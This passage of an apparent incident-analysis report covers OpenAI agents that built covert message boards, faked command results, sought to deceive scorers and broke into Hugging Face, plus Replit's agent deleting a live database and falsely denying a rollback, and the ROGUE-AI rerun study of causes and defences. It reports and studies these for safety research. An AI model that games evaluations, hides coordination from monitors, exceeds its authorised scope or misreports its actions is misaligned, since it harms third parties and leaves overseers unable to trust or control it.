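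The run continued, and the agents kept their administrator rights. Late on 4 July, they generated so much traffic that Artifactory stopped working. Responders investigated the outage the next day, found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, and took the service offline. On 6 July, they brought a rebuilt copy online. They had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, and limited the requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the old messages.

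These measures fixed a security flaw, but the message board had never depended on it. Agents still shared one copy of Artifactory and could leave messages there using the access they needed to install packages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The on-call responders had identified the board a week earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Managers at the ferry company that owned the Herald of Free Enterprise similarly knew of earlier voyages with open doors but had not told the other captains.

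OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It could have prevented the intrusion by first testing whether agents could still exchange messages or reach the internet. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### From the restart to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new runs. The main message board began when one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

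The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass this second check, which METR understands OpenAI had not set up. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about how the scoring worked.

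On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data they should have kept private. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process its datasets. They also gained administrator access to a connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

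Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

OpenAI found out about its involvement through a separate break-in. On 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

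The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found that an agent had faked the result of one of its own commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, intended as a first step towards deceiving the scorer. But they show that a log can record a command that never ran, which is another reason to compare an agent's log with the records of the systems it used.

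### The German wiki

Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months on DseWiki, a third-party programming site that anyone can edit, exchanging tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's evaluations and hide it from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

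Independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. It argued that the case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar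 cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

Without the date, we can't tell whether the wiki was another missed warning. If staff found the posts in June, they had one more reason to keep the evaluations switched off in July. If they found them in August, it was too late to prevent the intrusion, though the posts were still relevant to any investigation of it.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the researchers had found agent activity on twelve more websites. The researchers think these agents belonged to a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed them to use the web, so they had not needed to escape from anything.

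The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that American transparency laws did not cover such events. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, along with six reports from the previous six months. Because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI judges which cases count, and its first response to the wiki incident was that it resembled those already disclosed.

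### Why the problem grew

A few agents with broken tasks were able to become a group of hundreds because agents had shared access and tasks that nobody could complete, and were ready to take on other agents' goals.

At PocketOS, one agent could use any credential in the files it could read. Agents that share a message board can also use what the others find, so one agent's discovery of a Hugging Face credential increased the access of every agent that read the board. A security team that assessed each sandbox separately would have underestimated what the group could do.

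The evaluation also contained many tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that set. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be merely very hard, but METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

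The agents had no acceptable way to give up on such a task. Their instructions stated that any method except the intended one would fail, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes any credit for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist, and it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

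Once there, agents worked on projects that did little for their own tasks. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had recruiters find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' results. One agent agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational," even though it had a very large budget left.

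OpenAI had not authorised any of these assignments. But it had trained its models to divide work among themselves using an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. An assignment on the board may have looked much like a legitimate request from another agent, just as the purchasing agent's sub-agent had no reason to doubt its instructions.

METR had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The categories overlapped:

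| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

So most of them joined for something that could also have improved their own scores. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

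### Cheating that spreads between agents

More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined in. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions against concluding from this that the board turned well-behaved agents into attackers. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. This could also explain why no agent is known to have reported the others.

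Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly choosing which agents see the board. In the July runs the agents found it themselves, so the high rate of joining does not show how much the board changed their behaviour.

Cheating can also spread without persuasion. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving mathematical statements. One found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good methods found fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. But only 14% of the agents cheated, so a cheat that works does not necessarily spread to the whole group.

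### Whether missed warnings are enough to explain it

The chain from May to July explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but it may not explain why they attacked. One view is that impossible tasks, a shared service and inattentive supervisors produced the intrusion, and that almost any capable model might have done the same. The other is that training had given these models a tendency to pursue a high score by forbidden means, and that a list of missed warnings understates the importance of this motive. "Motive" here means a goal that guides a model's behaviour in many situations, and does not imply that the model has feelings.

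The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence for the second view. METR found that agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. One wrote "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that other agents were already carrying it out and that its own task was impossible, and concluded "We should continue." METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which alerted anyone.

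This evidence rules out the most innocent explanation, that nobody had made the limits clear. Unlike the purchasing agent's sub-agent, which could not have known that the firm was disputing an invoice, the ExploitGym agents knew which method their instructions allowed and put enormous effort into getting round that restriction.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. So the surroundings did not force every agent to behave the same way, and the model did not have a fixed intention that appeared in every run. Training seems to have made the behaviour likely, and the surroundings then made it more or less likely.

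METR's findings have important limits. It used only 10 to 30 transcripts to test whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its analysis agents but could not rule it out. It also found that they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

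METR does not choose between the two explanations. It says that impossible tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat, which brought them to Artifactory and then to the board. Its review did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, but its own review of the training runs makes the behaviour look less exceptional. One agent that had to recreate software without seeing the original found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which its tools could not do, so it took administrator rights over its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Over the runs that contributed to the research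 model, cheating and attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common. Unauthorised communication stayed at about the same rate overall, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

The rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July erased the old messages, so the new agents had nothing to copy, but within two days they invented another message board using a different method. The habit must therefore have come from the model, the situation or both. The situation had hardly changed, since many tasks were still impossible and the agents still shared a service, so this does not prove that training was responsible. The wiki is stronger evidence of a general tendency, because those agents had permission to use the web and cheated together anyway, but it is not known whether their tasks were solvable. Rerunning the first message-board step with a solvable task would help to separate the model's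 influence from the situation's.

OpenAI's strongest evidence that the agents' surroundings contributed to their behaviour comes from a later test. It ran ExploitGym with the software from one of its products and that product's system prompt, which includes an instruction to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than one-hundredth of its previous level. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments, but the effect is very large. It suggests that the agents understood the limit in July but gave it too little weight, and that suitable instructions can correct this. The tendency may still return under a different prompt, and OpenAI's researchers had good reason to test their models with simpler ones.

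Most published criticism concerns the investigation rather than the models' motives. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent inquiry impossible, and compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to stay on good terms with them. METR acknowledges that its effort not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced how it drafted and edited its findings, but it stands by its conclusions. The criticism matters to the dispute about motives because the review didn't cover training. The public has only OpenAI's account of the training, and the company has an interest in describing the incident as unusual.

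The two explanations are compatible if the chain starts with the model's training. OpenAI chose the tasks and the rewards, and in some cases it rewarded cheating by mistake. The resulting tendency to cheat was a latent condition, just as the shared credential was. Leaving it out of the analysis would excuse both the model and the people who trained it. The two conditions also need different remedies, because a better sandbox protects only one environment and the tendency is present wherever the company uses the model.

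The missed warnings were chances to limit what the research model learned in training, as well as to catch the agents. If the team that saw the message board in May had been able to stop the runs, the model would have had less opportunity to learn that such boards were useful.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped training it on 25 July. Its technical report also describes longer-term changes, some of which were still under way.

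| Change | What it could have altered |
|---|---|
| Artifactory removed from the agents' environment, and other shared services isolated or replaced | Agents have no common place to leave notes |
| Two independent layers of network controls around high-risk runs | One flaw is no longer enough to reach the internet |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes | Staff learn of the new board before the intrusion |
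| A pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | The run of 27 June stops |
| Rules on which behaviour to escalate and who decides | The sightings in May and June reach the leaders before the restart |
| Training that discourages cheating and unauthorised acts, with thresholds for intervening | Fewer agents look for a forbidden way round |

The rule about pausing is probably the most important change to how OpenAI handles alerts. On 27 June, the security tool worked and the responders correctly identified what was happening, but they had no rule that made pausing the default. OpenAI now expects staff to justify letting a run continue, and is building tools that can halt an evaluation across the whole company.

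OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. However, OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitoring may work less well on new behaviour. It also depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in their written reasoning. According to Nolan, OpenAI's tests of its later model Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning discloses about possible misbehaviour.

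The plan barely addresses the impossible tasks. OpenAI intends to train models to be more honest about their failures, and ExploitGym was still switched off in August. But the company announced no check for unsolvable tasks and no credit for agents that report a task as unsolvable. Such credit would give an agent a legitimate way to stop. It could also lead agents to abandon hard tasks, so the evaluators would have to know which tasks have a solution, and they may not know this for the 198 that no model has solved.

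## Testing the blamed cause: rerunning reported incidents

In the cases so far, the but-for test has been a thought experiment. Nobody could, for example, rerun that evening with Grigorev's agent and the state file in the right place. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to run such tests. It rebuilds a reported incident offline, makes a second copy that lacks only the suspected cause, and runs current AI models several times on both. Their main example is an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database.

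### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's agent by describing what he wanted and letting it write the code. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but on 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the production database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

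Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Development work and the live site shared one database, so a mistake during development could destroy live data. The freeze did nothing to prevent this, because it was only an instruction.

The agent then gave Lemkin false information. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results, fake data and an incorrect claim that a rollback was impossible. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost data he could have recovered in minutes.

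SFist (2025) describes the false statements as an attempted cover-up and quotes the agent's admission that it had "panicked". Neither is good evidence of what happened inside the model. An agent can say that a rollback is impossible when it hasn't checked, and this agent's confession is no more reliable than the one Jer Crane obtained from PocketOS's agent. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that Masad apologised and Replit began separating development databases from live ones.

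### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim with five parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the Replit rerun |
|---|---|---|
| T | The agent's task | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| E | The environment | A code repository under a freeze |
| H | The hazard, or the part of the environment that the report blames | A test suite that uses the live database |
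| a* | The agent's action | Running the tests |
| h | The harm | The loss of live records |

For a model M, the effect of the hazard is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

This is the probability of harm with the hazard minus the probability without it. The word "do" means that the experimenter sets whether the hazard is present, instead of observing cases where it already is or isn't. Companies that share a database between development and production may also be short of time and careless about backups, so a comparison of real companies would mix the effects of all three. The report's claim is correct for model M if τ_M is greater than zero.

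The copy without the hazard, the matched control, keeps everything that makes the harmful action attractive. In the Replit control, the agent faces the same bug and freeze and has the same reason to run the tests, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

A rerun has to meet five conditions:

- Some behaviour causes the harm when the hazard is present.
- No behaviour causes it when the hazard is absent.
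- The two copies differ only in the hazard.
- An ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report mentions.
- Every element comes from the report or a primary source, apart from neutral defaults that fill the gaps.

If the first three hold, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt environment. The last two determine how relevant that environment is to the original incident. To check the first two, Wang and colleagues run a reckless script in both copies, which must cause harm in one and not in the other.

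A program checks the files, records or payments at the end of each session to determine whether harm occurred. It ignores the agent's own report, which may omit or deny the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message did so in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49.

### What the Replit rerun found

In the rerun, a file in the repository explains that the test and live systems share a database. Running the tests recreates the table of executives, which wipes 1,206 live records. Agents using five current models wiped the records this way in about half of the sessions. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, so the estimated effect of the shared database is about 50 percentage points.

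That average hides a large difference between models. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further sessions, so for that model the rerun does not support the claim that the shared database causes the deletion. Wang and colleagues also ran the test in two finished products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In three sessions each, neither deleted anything, and both models asked for permission because of the freeze.

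The rerun also may not match what happened at SaaStr. In the rerun, agents destroy the records as a side effect of a normal test, whereas Lemkin's agent admitted to running unauthorised commands. Both copies include the freeze, so comparing them cannot show how much ignoring it mattered. The result is good evidence that a routine check can delete data when a database is shared, but weaker evidence that SaaStr lost its data this way.

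### From 253 reports to 108 reruns

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted the other two. AI agents did most of the searching, labelling and building, and a model from a different company reviewed each build.

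One of those two was the loss of a Swedish television season. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into a server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim in its headline the same morning, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and did not know of any AI involvement. The story spread abroad under headlines such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

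Two days later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation found no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the season had to be completely re-edited and its premiere moved to 2027. TV4's account is not conclusive, because TV4 was investigating a loss on its own programme and the coverage mentions no server log. Whether an AI or a person deleted the original, the failed backup was a but-for cause of the loss, because a working copy would have saved the edit.

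Wang and colleagues had 199 incidents left after excluding some, including those that no agent's decision had caused. They sorted these into 38 classes and built 108 reruns of 96 incidents, covering every class. The five models tested caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The most quoted result is likely to be that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its reruns. That figure combines several outcomes.

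| Outcome | Reruns |
|---|---|
| Harm with a current model, and a statistically significant difference from the control | 32 |
| Harm with a current model, but no significant difference | 23 |
| Harm with a current model, but no finished control session | 2 |
| Harm only with an older or weaker model | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds, after changes to the rerun | 16 |
| No harm | 12 |

The first five rows total 96 of 108 cases, or 89%. A single harmful session was enough for a case to count, so this is the share of cases in which the reported harm is possible with at least one model. The blamed cause has clear support with current models only in the 32 cases in the first row, or 30%.

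The 12 failures include the cloud versions of two incidents from earlier sections, Kiro's deletion of a live environment and the `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club. Public reports describe the harmful command in such cases but little of the conversation before it, so the researchers had to guess what led up to it. GPT-5.6-luna also deleted nothing in 30 reruns of Summer Yue's inbox case, although a different model had deleted emails in another team's version.

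A rerun without harm therefore does not refute a report. If no harm occurs in n sessions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is about

3.84 / (n + 3.84),

which is 20% for 15 sessions and 11% for 30. An agent that makes a mistake once in 1,000 runs would almost always pass such a test.

Differences between reruns explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. The five models were all recent, while the reruns ranged from wallets to web browsers, so the surroundings had far more room to vary. The gap is therefore limited evidence for blaming an agent's surroundings more than the model. The choice of model can matter a great deal, since 23 incidents recurred only with older or weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested separately on 63 of the reruns, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

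### The root causes

Two AI models labelled each incident with one root cause, and a third settled disagreements. The last column of this table gives the lowest and highest harm rates among the five models.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents | Harm rate in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from a web page, email or other outside source | 82 | 0–28% |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have checked or limited | 27 | 29–44% |
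| Goal overreach | Left its scope to reach its goal | 27 | 21–45% |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 17–21% |
| Untrusted component | Used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 | 49–73% |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 0–30% |
| Fabrication | Stated false facts that someone relied on | 6 | 0–20% |
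| Failure escalation | Made an error worse while trying to recover from it | 2 | 0–17% |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion or pressure | 1 | 0% |

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, is the most common label mainly because security researchers look for it. It accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were a wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21).

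When several causes fitted, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so they labelled the DataTalks.Club deletion a wrong target. That label leaves out Grigorev's decision to put two sites in one Terraform project, the permission checks he had switched off and the backups that disappeared with the database. The table is a reasonable guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make, but it cannot show how often a rushed deadline or a careless grant of access preceded them. A count based on the earliest cause in each chain might look very different.

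### Warnings and other defences

Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time to find out why agents took the harmful step. They used the reruns in which each model had caused harm most often, so the starting rates of harm are high by design.

| Change | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
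| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit rerun, the most effective note states that the tests drop the production database. The neutral note is the same length but doesn't mention the hazard, which rules out the possibility that any interruption would have made the agents more careful.

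But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and a company that knows its tests drop the production database should give the tests a separate database instead. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a company cannot remove, or that software can detect automatically, such as a command aimed at a live system.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences suggested in the incident reports or by the suppliers' repairs. Where they could, they added an adaptive variant, designed to cause the same harm while getting past the defence. These totals combine all five models.

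| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with the adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

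Tool checks often failed because they matched the form of an action rather than its effect. In one rerun, a check blocked the paths that a website had listed as off limits, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the data in all three sessions when the researchers moved it to an unlisted path. A well-designed check can work much better. When a tool changed after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions if the approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 if the software compared a fingerprint of the tool's description before each use.

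The perfect result for confirmation needs the most caution because the "user" was a simulation that approved only what the task had asked for. In Anthropic's approval study, most people accepted a clearly dangerous command. The rerun therefore shows how well confirmation works with an ideal reviewer. Even with that reviewer, GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (40%). The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation.

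### Changing one thing at the harmful step

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for causes in 208 individual harmful sessions. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this with a single edit, such as removing the request for the step or adding a warning. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note did not.

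In 118 sessions, at least one edit made the harm much less likely. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had not seen the hazard (53). Repeating the rule in the user's message helped in 32 sessions. These groups overlap because 62 sessions had more than one cause. In those sessions, changing either of two things would have made the harm much less likely, as one would expect if several weak points had combined.

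In another 42 sessions, the agent took the step at least four times out of five and no edit halved the harm, even when the last text the agent had read stated the hazard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of these sessions. Another 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated, and the remaining 34 fitted none of these groups.

Wang and colleagues describe the 42 as cases in which the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway, but the agent may not have recognised the danger. They used another model to read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had received text that showed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting. By contrast, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote beforehand that the attack was outside their task.

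### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency in charge, Services Australia, until 10 September. The email went to a public inbox, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

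Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him saying the agent had accessed "both public and non-public files", though apparently no personal information. He also complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government.

The cause is still in dispute. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reports finding archived code from the site that directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login, so the agent might not have needed to hack anything. OpenAI described something more serious in its email. It said the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions, created a small test file and read it back. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

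In the rerun, agents had a browser with a saved sign-in. The five models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 control sessions. This is one of ROGUE-AI's clearest results, but according to OpenAI's email, its agent needed no private account or password. The rerun therefore tested a different mechanism and didn't meet the condition that every element should come from the report. It shows that agents will readily use a sign-in that nobody told them to use, much as PocketOS's agent used a forgotten token, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal.

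### The message board

Wang and colleagues recreated only the first step of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents with impossible tasks began asking each other for help. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half could not finish because, according to a note in their files, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in the settings listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it.

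Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for one, the first after 62 seconds. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. When a rule prohibited messaging, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring that the others lacked, so the higher share does not show that the rule increased posting.

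Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that had their keys opened the board. This suggests that the impossible task was a cause of the coordination, along with the shared service. The models came from Anthropic, so this first step does not require OpenAI's training.

The rerun provides much less evidence about the attack itself. Asking for a missing key is reasonable, and no agent in the rerun cheated or broke into anything. OpenAI's agents also had to improvise a message board on a package service, while the agents in the rerun found one listed in their settings.

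### What public reports cannot establish

ROGUE-AI can estimate how often a model fails in a rebuilt incident, but not how often such incidents happen. Its catalogue grew from 63 eligible incidents in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. This may be because agents became more dangerous, companies used more of them, or journalists took more interest. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the reports, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

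The Agent Incident Registry by Kumar and colleagues has the same problem, which they examine in unusual detail. It contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation, but they point out that a quotation proves only that someone made the claim.

The share of records involving real harm depends heavily on which publishers are included. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of the records, and 24% of those involved real harm. One research site supplied 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

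A convincing pattern in the records can result from how incidents become public. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those about agents that needed approval. This gap does not show that approval prevents harm, because almost all the records about agents with approval come from researchers who found a weakness before anyone suffered from it. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how each event became public, the shares were 45% and 41%. Some of the groups behind that adjustment contain only one or two records, so the adjusted figures do not prove that approval is useless either.

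The registry also cannot show which safeguards work. In 390 of the 487 records, the source does not describe how the safeguards performed, and companies seldom announce that a safeguard has worked. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

Public reports are more useful for showing what tests leave out. InjecAgent, a widely used security test for agents, has 1,054 cases, and every one involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a code freeze without being attacked. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm.

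### Measuring how the links interact

ROGUE-AI tests one blamed cause at a time, so a cause that the test supports may not be the only one. Suppose that harm occurs in 50% of runs and that three links in the chain are each necessary for it. Removing any one of them prevents the harm, lowering its rate by 50 percentage points. The three effects add up to 150 points, but there were only 50 points of harm to remove, so the effects cannot be read as shares of the blame.

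A factorial experiment would test the links together by running every combination of them. For the Replit case, it could vary whether the tests share the live database, whether software enforces the freeze by blocking changes, and whether the user presses the agent to finish quickly, which makes eight conditions.

| Live database shared? | Freeze enforced by software? | Harm with time pressure | Harm without time pressure |
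|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0% |

A matched control, which compares only the first and third rows, would correctly identify the shared database as a cause but would not show that enforcing the freeze works equally well. The full table also shows that time pressure is a different kind of cause, one that makes the harm more likely only when both weaknesses are present.

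To measure how two weaknesses combine, let p₁₁ be the harm rate with both, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with only one, and p₀₀ the rate with neither. Their interaction is

(p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀).

With time pressure, the interaction is (50 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 50 percentage points, so the whole effect depends on the two weaknesses occurring together. If the rates had been 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%, the interaction would have been zero, and each weakness would have added to the harm separately.

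Such an experiment needs many more runs than a simple comparison. With 30 sessions in each condition, the margin of error for one interaction could be as large as 36 points in either direction, compared with at most about 14 points with 200 sessions. Eight conditions would then take 1,600 sessions and cost roughly $30 at the average price in Wang and colleagues' trials. Cost would become a problem only with many factors, since ten would require 1,024 combinations. Researchers could then run a carefully chosen subset.

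Differences between builds are a more serious limitation than the cost. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, and only 6 of the 11 pairs agreed on whether the incident repeated. An interaction found in one version might therefore be missing from another, so researchers would have to test several versions of each incident.

A rerun could include some organisational causes as text. For example, the task can mention a deadline, and removing such pressure lowered the harm to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. But the deadline may have had its harmful effect months earlier, when it led a team to use one database for everything. Rerunning the agent's session cannot measure that effect. Measuring it would require records of how companies set up their agents, including the many companies that never had an incident.
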